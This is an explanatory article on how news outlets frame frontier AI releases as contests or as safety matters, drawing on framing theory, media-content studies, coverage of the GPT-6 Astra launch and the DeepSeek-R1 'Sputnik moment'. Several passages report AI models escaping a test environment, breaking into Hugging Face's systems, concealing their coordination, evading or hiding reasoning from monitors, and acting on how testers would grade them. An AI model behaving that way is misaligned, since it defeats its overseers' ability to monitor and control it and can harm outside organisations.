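# Competition and safety framing in news coverage of frontier AI releases

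## What does it mean to frame an AI release as a contest or as a safety matter?

Companies such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, regularly release new artificial intelligence (AI) models. A launch is a frontier release when the new model is at or near the highest capability then available, even if only a restricted group can use it. A reporter who uses the competition frame treats the launch as a move in a contest that some country or company is winning or losing. A reporter who uses the safety frame writes about the harm the model could do, the evidence for that harm and the safeguards in place. Reporters can write both kinds of story about the same launch, often from the same documents.

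### What a frame is

*Framing* (2015), the Danish translation of a 1993 article by the communication scholar Robert Entman, gives a much-cited definition. A writer frames a matter by selecting some parts of it and making them prominent, in a way that suggests what the problem is, what caused it, how to judge those involved and what the remedy would be. In Entman's example, American foreign news during the Cold War presented civil wars as the problem, communist rebels as the cause, atheistic aggression as the moral judgment and American support for the other side as the remedy. One sentence can suggest several of these four elements, many sentences suggest none, and a text can have a frame without all four.

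Suppose a company launches a model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software. Reporters could accurately frame the release as either a contest or a safety matter. In a contest story, the problem is that a rival has fallen behind, and the cause is the winner's bigger computers or better engineers. Reporters praise whoever moved fastest, and the remedy is for the loser to spend more and launch sooner. In a safety story, the problem is that somebody could use the model to break into a hospital's network, and the cause is a dangerous ability with weak controls. Reporters judge the company by how careful it was, and the remedy might be restricted access or longer testing.

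Framing depends as much on what writers leave out as on what they include. Entman argues that before the Gulf War of 1990–91, American news presented two options, immediate war or sanctions probably followed by war, and left out negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait. Politicians disagreed vigorously, but only within those two options. Journalists can follow the rules of objectivity and still produce such narrow coverage, because a few contrary facts scattered through a story do not give readers a second interpretation of equal prominence. Similarly, people can argue vigorously over whether OpenAI or Anthropic has the better model without considering other ways to interpret a release.

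A story's frame is different from its tone, though the two are easy to confuse. "OpenAI overtakes Anthropic" is good news for OpenAI and "OpenAI slips behind Anthropic" is bad news, but both are contest stories. Entman complained that researchers who do content analysis (the systematic coding of many news items to count what they contain) often just add up the positive and negative statements and infer the meaning from the total, without asking which statements were prominent. Such a count would not distinguish a positive safety story from a positive contest story.

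Agenda-setting is a separate concept, the influence of news on which issues people and governments consider important. A week of front-page stories about AI might make the subject seem more important to the public whichever frame the reporters chose. The two concepts overlap, though, because Entman's definition of framing also rests on prominence. Graves-Sandriman (2026), in *A Model of Frame Categories for Analyzing Media Discourse of Emerging Technologies*, cites critics who call definitions of this type "too loose to have practical value". She tightens hers with four tests from Cappella and Jamieson. A frame must have recognisable concepts and wording, be common in journalism, be easy to distinguish from other frames, and be visible to people other than the researcher. The competition frame has easily recognised wording, such as "race", "overtake" and "lead", but is harder to distinguish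 from other frames.

Finding a frame in a text is not evidence of how it affects readers. In *News framing*, de Vreese distinguishes frame-building, which is how frames emerge, from frame-setting, the interplay between media frames and what audiences already think. A framing effect is a change in opinion caused by how a matter is presented, with the facts held as constant as possible. In the best-known demonstration, which Entman retells, the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. The certain option was chosen by 72% of people when it was described as "200 people saved" and by 22% when the same option was described as "400 people die".

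The two versions in that experiment are logically identical, so it isolates the effect of wording. Scholars call this equivalence framing. Contest and safety stories use emphasis framing, in which writers emphasize different aspects of a subject, so the stories usually contain different facts. Researchers who compare them have to consider whether readers responded to the frame or to new information.

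### Who is competing

The best-studied relative of the competition frame is strategy coverage of elections, which scholars also call game or horse-race coverage. It reports who is ahead and by what tactics, rather than what the candidates would do in office. In AI news, benchmarks take the place of opinion polls. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which testers score and compare models, and like a poll, it gives reporters a new number and a leader to name. But an election has a date, a count and a winner, while nobody has agreed on what would end a contest in AI. This difference weakens the analogy and matters when applying results from experiments on voters to AI coverage.

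*RheFrameDetect* (Ghosh and Loustaunau, 2021), which presents software for finding the competition frame in news articles, gives the most explicit rule for what counts as that frame. A passage qualifies if it describes AI development as a competition between two or more actors. A sentence about China "outpacing" other countries in 5G development qualifies because one side gains relative to another. A sentence about a company "under fire" and "besieged" doesn't qualify, despite its military language, because it describes only one actor's situation. A sentence about the US–China trade war doesn't qualify either, because that war isn't about AI.

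The contest is geopolitical when the rivals are countries, usually the United States and China, and commercial when they are companies. Ghosh and Loustaunau put both under one label, but the remedies differ. If a country is behind, the natural remedies are government policies such as subsidies, export controls or lighter regulation. If OpenAI is behind Anthropic, that is a problem for OpenAI's managers and investors, and most readers have no stake in fixing it.

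Some sentences can be read as describing either a corporate or a geopolitical contest. In one of Ghosh and Loustaunau's examples, the Chinese company iFlyTek beats Facebook, DeepMind and IBM's Watson in speech-processing competitions. The named rivals are firms, but many readers will take the sentence to mean that China is beating America. The simplest rule is to classify the contest by the rivals the writer names, and to record a geopolitical contest as well only if the writer makes their nationality matter.

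### Who gets hurt, and how

Safety stories come in at least three kinds, and they differ mostly in Entman's second function, the cause.

In a misuse story, a person uses the model to plan a crime or write code to attack a power grid, and the remedy is to control who has access and what the model will refuse. In a story about loss of human control, the model acts outside the limits its developers set, or they can no longer monitor it properly. Restricting customers doesn't help much there, since the developers themselves may lose control. A third kind of story covers harms that are occurring or have already occurred, such as a chatbot's effect on a vulnerable teenager or a break-in. A reporter can cover these without forecasting anything and can interview the people affected.

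Categories of safety concern also overlap. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped a sealed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The incident was both a loss of control and a harm that had already occurred, so a careful coder would record the cause and the timing separately.

Even within one kind of story, the cause a report identifies can change what the story means. The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* compares the Hugging Face break-in with three incidents that Anthropic found when it reviewed 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. OpenAI's agents coordinated and concealed what they were doing. Anthropic's models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a misconfigured test environment gave them live internet access, and they reached the real systems of three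 organisations. The Next Web says a headline that Claude "hacked" three companies would get the mechanism backwards. OpenAI's case calls for better-behaved models or better monitoring, while the first step in Anthropic's is to check the network settings.

### What reporters received with GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. As is usual for a frontier release, reporters received an announcement, a benchmark table, a system card and access terms, each of which lends itself to a different story.

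OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, introduced "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". "Aligned" means roughly that the model does what people intend and stays within the bounds they set. OpenAI also briefed journalists, and its president, Greg Brockman, ended the briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era". AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which people define in many ways. ARC Prize, a foundation that runs some of the benchmarks, defines it as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

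The benchmark table set the release up as a contest, with columns for two OpenAI models, three from Anthropic and one from Google. Astra won many of the rows but not all of them. On a composite intelligence index, it scored 61.2 against 65.7 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. All six coding rows had a figure for at least one rival's model, but only one of the six alignment rows did. A reporter on a tight deadline could use the table to rank the models on coding, but could hardly rank them on safety.

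The most widely reported number was the score on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the player must work out without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two results for Astra from the same day. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard set-up, which is the same for every company and lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% with a set-up that preserved its hidden reasoning between steps and compressed long sessions, features that OpenAI had designed for it. ARC Prize uses the standard score for like-for-like comparison between companies. It called the results a major milestone and added that it was not claiming Astra is AGI.

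OpenAI's table listed Astra's score of 99.9%, with a footnote about changed settings, beside 7.8% for its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* later pointed out that the 7.8% came from the standard set-up, and admitted that the site's own launch coverage had repeated both scores without the caveat. Astra scored 96.7% in the OpenAI-specific set-up even with its reasoning effort set to "none", but only 62.7% at full effort in the standard one. A fair comparison of the two models would have been 62.7% against 7.8%. That is still an enormous jump, so the mistake didn't change which model was ahead, but it did make the benchmark look solved.

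A system card is the document in which a developer reports a model's capabilities, test results and safeguards at release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) had material for all three kinds of safety story:

- On misuse, Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach "Critical", a level of cybersecurity capability in the company's own framework for dangerous abilities. With the right tools it can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step.
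- On human control, Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring it could sometimes do so, although OpenAI also found it less likely overall to break security and safety restrictions.
- On harms to ordinary users, there were tests of how the model handles self-harm, eating disorders and emotional reliance when the user is under 18.

On 9 September, after the launch, OpenAI also expanded the card's account of the limits of the alignment tests, which launch-day stories therefore could not include. The added passage explains that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

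Astra went first to a limited set of organisations, and paying ChatGPT users were due to get it over the following days. OpenAI had announced that only a group of testers would initially be able to use it for advanced cybersecurity work. The general release version would help with tasks such as reviewing code for flaws but would refuse to build working exploits. Reporters can present such limits as a precaution in a safety story or as a nuisance in a consumer story.

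### What the newsrooms made of it

Axios (2026) built its headline, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, on Brockman's phrase. Strictly speaking, the headline fits neither frame, because it mentions no losing rival and no danger. It presents the release as a milestone, which researchers on technology news tend to classify as "progress". The article itself contained a good deal of safety material. The question of how safely anyone could deploy such agents came in the second paragraph, the Critical rating in the middle, and the decline in monitorability near the end. Only one line covered rivals, noting that Anthropic, Meta and Google also updated their models that week.

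Semafor's headline, *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (Ruberry, 2026), is neutral and mentions only the terms of access. The article's summary line presents the release as a commercial contest, with OpenAI claiming to have surpassed Anthropic's most advanced models. A researcher who coded only headlines would therefore record no frame, while one who coded the summaries would record competition.

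In *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, 'the world's most intelligent and aligned model'*, Schoon (2026) of 9to5Google repeated OpenAI's superlative in the headline and ended it with "that you can't use just yet". The headline mentions the restriction but gives no reason for it.

*GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026), published in Research & Development World, reports the numbers carefully. Its headline gives the like-for-like score first and explains the higher one with the phrase "with custom adapter." It also shows that a benchmark story need not be a contest story, because it gives Astra's results on a test without comparing them to another model's.

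Android Central's headline *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* frames the release as a safety matter in a reassuring way. In Entman's terms, it contains a problem (hacking) and a remedy that is apparently already working. The line underneath is less reassuring and moves from misuse to loss of control, describing a model capable of hiding its reasoning from internal monitors.

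The Next Web used both frames in one headline, which was about overtaking Anthropic "with a model that sometimes tries to evade oversight". The body of the article also treated the two halves as connected, and it reported that the Financial Times had presented the launch as an attempt to retake the technical lead from Anthropic ahead of a planned stock market listing. The second half of the headline is less well supported than the first. The finding in OpenAI's launch post came from tests in which testers explicitly asked the model to evade monitoring. Those tests measure an ability, whereas "sometimes tries" describes a habit. The headline isn't baseless, since the system card discusses cases in which the model acted on its reasoning about how testers would grade it, but readers wouldn't guess from it that testers had asked for the evasion.

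These six headlines illustrate the frames. They are not a sample, and nobody should infer from them how often newsrooms use either one.

### Stories that are both

The sentence "the race led the company to shorten testing" describes both a contest and a safety problem. In terms of Entman's functions, the problem is an undertested model and the rivalry is its cause. The sentence "safety testing made the company lose its lead" combines the same elements, but the problem is losing, testing is the cause, and the obvious remedy is to test less. A search for the words "race", "lead" and "safety" would match both sentences, although a reader who accepted one would want roughly the opposite of a reader who accepted the other.

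The two frames also mix when companies compete on safety. OpenAI said in its announcement that Astra caused fewer misaligned outcomes than any other frontier model tested, which is both evidence about harm and a claim that Astra ranks first.

When a story mixes the two frames, a coder can mark every frame that appears. Ghosh and Loustaunau had annotators mark an article if it contained at least one instance of the competition frame, then mark the paragraphs that contained it, then the exact phrases. Under that rule, "the race led the company to shorten testing" counts as competition, and a second coding for safety would count it too. This records both frames but gives a passing mention of a "race" in the last paragraph as much weight as a headline. Alternatively, the coder can choose one dominant frame based on the headline, the opening and which frame supplies the problem. The testing sentence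 would then be coded as safety. Graves-Sandriman does something similar, placing a frame that fits two of her categories in the one with the closer connection. Choosing one frame gives tidier totals but hides how many stories were mixed.

The sensible procedure is to record whether each frame is present and then which one defines the problem. People have to make at least some of these judgements, or check the software that makes them. Graves-Sandriman counted words by computer and then went through each article by hand, because a word search doesn't capture context.

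Coders will not always agree on whether a text contains the contest frame. Ghosh and Loustaunau had two people independently code a tenth of their documents, and report agreement of 97% on whole articles and 87% on paragraphs. Paragraphs without the frame outnumbered paragraphs with it by about 13 to 1. If the reported percentages are not corrected for chance, two coders marking paragraphs at random at that rate would also agree on about 87% of them. On whole articles, chance agreement would be about 88%, so 97% is well above chance. Coders can apparently tell whether an article contains the frame, but it is much less clear whether they can reliably identify which paragraph it is in.

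## How common is the competition frame in AI news?

From 2012 to 2020, about 1.4% of American news articles that mentioned AI described it as a contest. The researchers who measured this also counted three other frames, each of which was less common. Since ChatGPT launched in November 2022, researchers have mostly measured other things, such as topics, tone and language about danger, so the evidence for recent years is indirect. Almost all of it concerns AI news in general, not just stories about new models.

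### One AI article in 74

For *Contending Frames* (2021), Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank, searched 7.9 million articles from 325 American news sources and found 125,567 that mentioned AI. They counted four frames: competition (between governments or companies), "killer robots" (weapons that attack without human supervision), "world without work" (AI replacing human labour) and "economic gold rush" (AI making the world economy much richer).

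| Frame | Articles, 2012–2020 | Share of the four frames' total | Share of all AI articles | Articles in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 1,702 | 48% | 1.4% | 728 |
| World without work | 688 | 19% | 0.5% | 301 |
| Economic gold rush | 670 | 19% | 0.5% | 337 |
| Killer robots | 480 | 14% | 0.4% | 96 |

An article with two frames counts once under each, so the rows add up to 3,540, but only 3,207 different articles had at least one of the four frames.

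The 48% and 1.4% figures are both correct, but they can be quoted to support opposite claims about whether the competition frame dominates AI news. The 48% depends on which other frames the researchers counted, and it would have fallen if they had added a fifth and a sixth. The 1.4% depends on what counts as an AI article. The 125,567 articles included stock-market reports, passing mentions of AI, and promotional pieces whose only point was that AI improved a product. Few of those could have had a frame about AI's place in the world.

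The yearly number of stories using the competition frame grew mainly because AI coverage grew. As a share of AI articles, these stories peaked in 2015, fell and then levelled off, reaching 1.3% in 2020. Imbrie and colleagues suggest that general news outlets converged on the frame after specialist foreign-policy outlets had taken it up, but a share that levels off at around 1% is weak evidence for that.

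### What the search could find

Imbrie and colleagues searched the 125,567 articles with software instead of reading them. They designed the search using 10,000 articles they had annotated for an earlier study. For the competition frame, the software looked for a mention of AI within 20 characters of a term such as "arms race", "battle", "rivalry", "superiority" or "Sputnik".

Twenty characters is three or four words, so "the AI arms race" qualifies. The search would probably miss "OpenAI overtakes Anthropic", which is about competition but contains none of the terms that the paper lists. It could also wrongly count an announcement of a student AI competition, which has the right words close together, and perhaps a report on the use of AI in an armed conflict.

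Imbrie and colleagues checked 250 articles in which their search had found no frame and judged that six should have counted. If the same share (2.4%) of the roughly 122,000 articles without a frame should have counted, the search missed about 2,900, nearly as many as the 3,207 it found. The real share of AI articles with one of the four frames could therefore be about 5%, twice the published figure. Because this extrapolation rests on only six articles, the number missed could be anywhere from about 1,000 to about 6,000, and those articles may not have been contest stories. Even so, 1.4% looks more like a minimum than an estimate.

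Many of the articles were press releases rather than work by journalists. Three distribution services, PR Newswire, PRWeb and Business Wire, supplied about 43% of the AI articles and 30% of those with the competition frame. PR Newswire alone had 380 articles with the frame, more than any other source. Excluding the three services, about 1.7% of the AI articles used the competition frame. At The New York Times the share was nearer 3%, or 105 articles, but the newspaper used the killer robots frame more often, in 121 articles. The database did not include The Wall Street Journal, The Washington Post or The Verge, all of which cover AI heavily.

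The bigger problem for comparing competition and safety coverage is that Imbrie and colleagues had no safety frame. Their search terms for the "killer robots" frame included "existential risk", "threat to humanity" and "human control". An article about a scientist's warning that a future AI system might escape its developers would therefore have been counted as a weapons story or not at all. The killer robots frame was almost as common as the competition frame in 2015 and the least common in 2020, but this doesn't show whether safety reporting also fell. One frame they suggested for later research but did not count, "house of cards", is closer to safety. It covers brittle systems that fail in unfamiliar conditions.

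### Countries or companies

The CSET figures count geopolitical and commercial competition together. Companies on a CSET list of AI firms made up 36% of the organisations named in contest articles, and American government bodies made up 17%. Google appeared more often than any other organisation. So a good part of the frame probably concerned business rivalry, although an article that names Google may still be about China. Imbrie and colleagues recommended that later researchers separate the two kinds of competition.

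Nguyen and Hekman (2022), in *A 'New Arms Race'?*, looked only at the geopolitical form of the competition frame. They compared how The Washington Post and Hong Kong's South China Morning Post portrayed the rivalry between China and the United States in 3,055 texts, using manual coding and software that searched for names and listed words. Both newspapers described AI as versatile and full of potential. The Washington Post was more critical of the technology, while the South China Morning Post presented it as a driver of economic growth and global influence. Because the study covered only two newspapers, it cannot show how common the frame is elsewhere.

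The commercial form is harder to count because it often has no special vocabulary. Tech Policy Press' *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* accuses The New York Times of centring its AI coverage on commercial players and their continuing "storylines". In one example, a reporter moved from a research group's right to investigate online harm to Elon Musk's other lawsuits. A search for "arms race" would miss this example, although readers who follow the feuds between technology companies would recognise the storyline.

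### Contest stories under other labels

After ChatGPT's release, several teams sorted AI news by topic. *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News* (Xian, Li and colleagues, 2024) covers 24,827 English-language articles from 703 outlets, published between January 2018 and November 2023. Software grouped the articles into 100 clusters by similarity of wording. Two of the researchers then independently assigned each cluster to one of ten topics, and their agreement was high. The largest topic was corporate technological development (19% of articles), followed by regulation and security (16%) and business (13%).

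Competition was not one of the ten topics, and each article could have only one topic. One South China Morning Post headline in the sample reads that Chinese technology giants "race to build country's best AI chatbot". That article most likely went under corporate technological development, alongside stories in which no rival appears. The regulation and security topic includes AI's risks, but also new laws and ordinary cybersecurity news about phishing emails, so it doesn't measure the number of safety stories.

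In *Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media*, Nguyen and Wischnewski (2026) used a similar method on 18,032 articles published from 2022 to 2024 by 15 outlets in Europe, Asia, North America and the Middle East. They sorted their clusters into 24 broad groups, and the one they call "techno-capitalist" dominated worldwide. Risk and ethics were a secondary emphasis in Europe and North America, while Asian outlets gave more space to education, applications and industry. Techno-capitalist stories are presumably about companies, products and markets. Many will mention a competitor, but the label does not distinguish stories about competition from other business news, such as earnings reports.

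Nguyen and Wischnewski also found that only about 9% of the articles were mainly about large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, so findings about AI news in general may not hold for coverage of model releases. Even these articles mentioned ChatGPT far more often than its competitors. ChatGPT appeared in 82.5% of them, Google's Gemini or its predecessor Bard in 15.7%, and Claude in 2.5%.

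### Caution, cost and danger

*The Many Morals of AI* (2026) measured something closer to the safety frame, but it also did not count how often articles used the competition frame. Piper and Pearman asked two language models to state the lesson of each of 8,924 AI articles, published by 12 English-language outlets between January 2022 and September 2024. The lessons of North American articles concerned risk, scepticism, exploitation and greed more often than those of articles from China, India and the Middle East. North American articles put less stress on some other values, including "competitiveness". This is weak evidence about the competition frame, because a newspaper can praise competitiveness without reporting who is ahead, and vice versa.

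The caution in North American AI coverage also partly reflects the negative tone of the region's news in general. Piper and Pearman compared the AI articles with 4,000 others that were not mainly about AI. In North America, about 33% of the AI articles were negative, compared with 41% of the others. North American AI stories were 15 percentage points more likely than stories elsewhere to carry a cautionary lesson, but the gap shrank to 5 points once the researchers allowed for negative tone. The two language models' lists of the most frequent keywords overlapped only modestly, so the exact figures are less reliable than the direction of the results.

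For *Disappointment or hype?* (2026), Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen had people read 208 articles from The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal. The articles date from July 2021 to June 2022, before ChatGPT was released. Benefits were more prominent than costs in 46% of them, and costs were more prominent in 37%. More than half mentioned AI's shortcomings, but few described AI as a revolution or claimed that it might threaten humanity's existence. The benefit and cost figures don't measure how common the competition frame is, because a story in which Google overtakes Microsoft could emphasize benefits, costs or neither.

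*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) comes closest to studying a release. It covers 5,846 articles that mentioned AI, published by 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites in the six months before and the six months after ChatGPT's launch. After the launch, the average number of articles rose from 132 to 842 a month, and the share with at least one expression of danger rose from 37.7% to 44.8%.

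Ryazanov and colleagues use "frame" more narrowly than Entman does. They used software that recognises the kind of situation a word describes. The verb "warn", for example, describes a situation with a speaker and a topic. Their danger list covered warnings and risks, as well as related subjects such as deception, weapons and crime. An article counted if any sentence about AI contained at least one such word.

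The rise from 37.7% to 44.8% may be partly because the average article mentioned AI about a third more often after the launch, which gave it more chances to contain a danger word. But danger language also grew from 1.76% to 2.19% of all the situations the software identified, and longer articles do not explain that. Two people read 400 of the sentences that contained danger language. AI was the source of the danger in about a third of the sentences from before the launch and about two-thirds of those from after it. Some of the rest described AI as protection against a danger.

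Language about danger became more common after ChatGPT's release, but the researchers did not establish that the release caused the change. They also did not count stories about competition, which may have become more common too. Both kinds of language can appear in the same sentence, as in one of their examples, about the threat that ChatGPT posed to Google's search business.

### The "AI arms race" in 2026

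The most recent figures come from CARMA, a company that sells media analysis to public relations departments. Its report *Perceptions of AI* (Sanchis, 2026) analysed 6,006 articles from 500 major outlets in 45 markets, covering January to June 2026. Of the 16 "narratives" about AI that the report tracks, "AI arms race" came fourth, behind "AI as a productivity miracle", "AI needs guardrails" and "AI as a trusted partner".

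The order depends heavily on how CARMA divided up the subject. Its arms race narrative covers the rivalry between the United States and China, chips, defence and governments that want their own AI systems. It has no equivalent narrative for commercial rivalry, such as OpenAI against Anthropic. Safety concerns are spread over several narratives, including "AI needs guardrails", "AI is out of control" and "AI as an existential threat". If CARMA had added a commercial narrative or combined the safety ones, the ranking might have been different. CARMA also gives no percentages, so fourth place could be close to first or far behind it.

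In geopolitical coverage, competition between China and the United States made up 41% of what CARMA calls flashpoints. Adding export controls and the semiconductor race brings the share to two-thirds, far more than any war the report lists.

CARMA has no obvious commercial reason to overstate how common the arms-race frame is. But its report is market research, with recommendations for communications professionals, and it omits the coding rules and how often coders agreed. It is therefore much more useful as a rough guide to 2026 coverage than as a measurement.

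### Who is quoted

Readers hear most from business leaders. In the first half of 2026, chief executives made up 30% of the leading commentators in CARMA's sample and other senior executives 25%. Regulators accounted for 22%, academics for 14%, and campaign groups and think tanks together for 3%. Sanchis's summary says chief executives were "almost half" of the voices, which does not match her own chart. CARMA's *OpenAI owns the AI conversation*, a trade-press story about the company's analysis of 12,000 articles, puts the chief executives' share at 43% for 2025. It is hard to say whether their share really fell, since CARMA may have grouped the speakers differently in the two reports.

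Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI together received 60% of the coverage of AI company leaders in 2025 and 58% in the first half of 2026. Because they are direct competitors, a story that quotes them both can convey competition without using the word "race".

Articles that quote companies tend to be more favorable. About three-quarters of the articles that Vicsek and colleagues studied cited someone from a business. Of the articles that cited only people with a stake in the AI product under discussion, 71% mainly stressed benefits, compared with 12% of those that cited only people with no such stake, or nobody. Some of that gap must come from the subject, because reporters covering a scandal look for different sources from reporters covering a product. Activists, the most critical group, appeared in 8 of the 208 articles.

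### Why the figures disagree

How common the competition frame appears to be depends mostly on how a study defines it. Imbrie and colleagues found a contest in 1.4% of AI articles, counting only those where two particular expressions appeared almost next to each other. Ryazanov and colleagues found danger in 44.8%, but a single word such as "risk" in any sentence about AI was enough to count. The figures therefore don't show that danger is thirty times as common. A researcher who applied the looser rule to words like "rival", "ahead" and "beat" would find many more contests.

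The choice of outlets can reverse a result. In Vicsek and colleagues' sample, The Wall Street Journal stressed benefits over costs by about two to one, whereas The Washington Post leaned clearly towards costs. Results also vary by country. Xian and colleagues assigned 38% of Indian articles to corporate technological development, while in Britain the largest topic was regulation and security, with 31%. A sample full of press releases will be more positive in tone.

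None of the academic studies of whole articles covers news published after 2024, so they miss the Hugging Face break-in and every model that would now count as a frontier release. CARMA's figures run to June 2026, but its categories don't match those of any other study, so it would be a mistake to combine the two sets of results into a trend.

Some researchers analyze only headlines. The preprint *The Artificial Intelligence Narrative* covers 20,581 of them, from August 2024 to July 2025. It classifies 18.3% as positive and 5.1% as negative, and nearly two-thirds as taking no clear position on either time or tone. Headlines are short, so an analyst will find fewer frames in them than in full articles, as with Semafor's neutral headline on GPT-6 Astra. But many people read only the headline, and a headline count may better reflect the coverage they see.

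### Nobody seems to have counted release stories

None of these researchers coded coverage of frontier releases to compare competition framing with safety framing, and there may be no published study that does. Claims that reporters usually treat a new model as a move in a race, or usually as a danger, are therefore based on examples.

Two studies suggest that launches bring business news and optimism, while policy events bring stories about risk. Xian and colleagues found that stories about corporate technological development jumped in the two weeks from 12 February 2023, just after Google had announced Bard and Microsoft had launched a new version of its Bing search engine. Stories about regulation and security also jumped in early May, around the time of a White House meeting with technology executives. CARMA found that positive coverage in 2025 rose around model launches, conferences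 and large investments, then faded. But neither study shows whether the launch stories named a winner, and favourable product reviews would fit the pattern as well as stories about a race.

A proper count would not be hard. Researchers could collect everything a fixed list of outlets published in the week after each of a dozen releases, exclude press releases, and have two people code the rest for both frames. A few hundred articles would probably be enough to tell whether either frame dominates.

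## How did DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 become stories about who is winning?

In 2025 reporters covered the release of DeepSeek-R1 as a race between the United States and China, and the releases of OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 as a race between companies. For GPT-5 and Gemini 3, the evidence of who was ahead came mostly from benchmark scores that the companies themselves had picked.

### A week's delay

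DeepSeek, a Chinese company backed by a hedge fund, released R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 is a "reasoning" model, which works through a problem at length before it answers, and anyone could download it for free. According to *DeepSeek's Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race*, an essay from the Washington think tank CSIS, three other Chinese labs announced models at about the same time and claimed they matched OpenAI's o1. CSIS thought the Chinese government had probably orchestrated the timing, but gave no evidence.

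The big stories came a week later. On Sunday 26 January the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment" on X. On Monday shares in Nvidia, which makes the chips that most AI companies rely on, fell 17%, wiping almost $600 billion off its market value. WBHM's *DeepSeek*, a public-radio report from that week, had a headline about whether a little-known Chinese start-up had caused a "Sputnik moment".

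R1 did not change between 20 and 27 January. The most repeated claim, that training had cost only $5.6 million, dated from December, when DeepSeek published the figure with V3, the model from which it developed R1. Gregory Allen of CSIS told the radio reporters that the figure covered only the final, successful training run, and compared it to pricing a new drug by the one clinical trial that worked. The new development on 27 January was the crash, which gave reporters a huge figure to cite and an American loser to write about.

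The delay in coverage also made it easy to get the order of events wrong. Monash Lens' *DeepSeek's AI*, an article by a scholar of technology coverage, places R1's announcement soon after Donald Trump announced $500 billion of investment in AI infrastructure, and raises the possibility that DeepSeek chose the timing to show Chinese superiority. But Trump made his announcement on 21 January, the day after R1 came out.

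The experts whom WBHM interviewed were much calmer than the headline. One called R1 a "very legitimate triumph of Chinese engineering" but saw no threat to America's position. Allen argued that the United States could copy China's advantages but that China could not copy America's, at least not soon. But they were all discussing how far ahead America still was and whether its restrictions on chip exports had failed. Nobody in the report discusses what R1 might help a malicious user do.

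### What the Sputnik comparison claims

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik 1, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. The Observer column *DEEPSEEK AND THE NOT-SO-SPUTNIK MOMENT* (Malik, 2025) quotes a confidential White House report expressing concern that American prestige had "sustained a severe blow". Washington reshaped its space programme in response, and American astronauts walked on the moon in July 1969.

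Calling R1 a "Sputnik moment" supplies most of a frame: the problem is that America has lost its lead, the cause is a rival state's determination, and the remedy is a national effort on the scale of Apollo. Because readers know America won the space race, the comparison also implies that the remedy will work.

R1 did surprise people, as Sputnik had. American export controls, which began in 2022, were supposed to keep the best chips out of China, and many people assumed that they would keep Chinese labs well behind. But Sputnik did something new, while R1, as Malik points out, was about as capable and as flawed as existing chatbots. The novelty was that it was cheap. CSIS adds that the Soviets built Sputnik largely without American expertise, whereas DeepSeek trained its models on American chips and drew on American research. A satellite launch is also a single event that succeeds or fails,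 while AI companies replace their models every few months. DeepSeek also gave its model away, whereas the Soviets kept their rocket technology secret.

The CSIS essay lists several of these objections to the Sputnik analogy, but it still treats AI as a race and judges proposals partly by whether they help America win. It describes R1 as a new chapter in the contest and concludes that it is "not a Sputnik moment, yet". It also recommends a government programme to test AI models for bias, which sounds like a safety measure. The reasons it gives include public trust, but also keeping the models "globally relevant" and attracting investment to American research.

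Malik suspected that the world would have applauded R1 and moved on if students at an American university had made it. I doubt the stock market would have. Investors sold Nvidia because they feared that AI companies would need fewer chips, and a cheap American model could have frightened them just as much. Malik's suspicion is more plausible for the news coverage, since the comparison to Sputnik depended on R1 coming from a Chinese company. Malik also worried that attention to R1's origins would make privacy and censorship look like Chinese problems, when all AI products raise them.

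The Monash scholar worries that the first framing of a technology tends to stick because it arrives before anyone knows what the technology means. After scientists announced the cloning of Dolly the sheep in 1997, fears about human cloning quickly led many governments to ban human cloning. One example can't establish a rule, and the ban might have been sensible anyway. Still, most of the early argument about R1 was about whether it was a "breakthrough", which people judged by counting chips.

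### How the story looked from China

Viola Zhou, who covers Chinese technology for the news site Rest of World, told the Columbia Journalism Review that reporters often assume every Chinese company, and even every employee, is trying to beat America. After R1 came out, she read what DeepSeek's researchers were posting on X. They were proud of the work and discussing technical problems with researchers at American companies. They seemed to regard R1 as a scientific result to share with their peers. One of her sources said that young people in China had been inspired by OpenAI and were not trying to unseat America.

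Public posts are a poor guide to private motives, and Zhou allowed that there might be some nationalism too. She also explained why American readers seldom hear from the people involved. An American chief executive with a successful product will be on television the next day, while a Chinese one keeps quiet, partly because "whatever they say becomes part of a US-China story". So some people who could complicate the contest story don't speak publicly because they expect to be made part of it. Foreign reporters also struggle to get visas, and Chinese citizens usually can't work as correspondents for foreign outlets in China. Zhou herself reports from abroad, by phone and by following people online.

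Chinese official media had no such shortage of access, and they told the story differently to different audiences. *Narrating DeepSeek to the Self and the Other* (Lupano, 2025) compared 27 commentaries on the Chinese website of the People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, with 15 articles in its Italian edition. The Italian edition covered DeepSeek first, on 31 January, and the earliest Chinese commentary to mention it appeared on 6 February.

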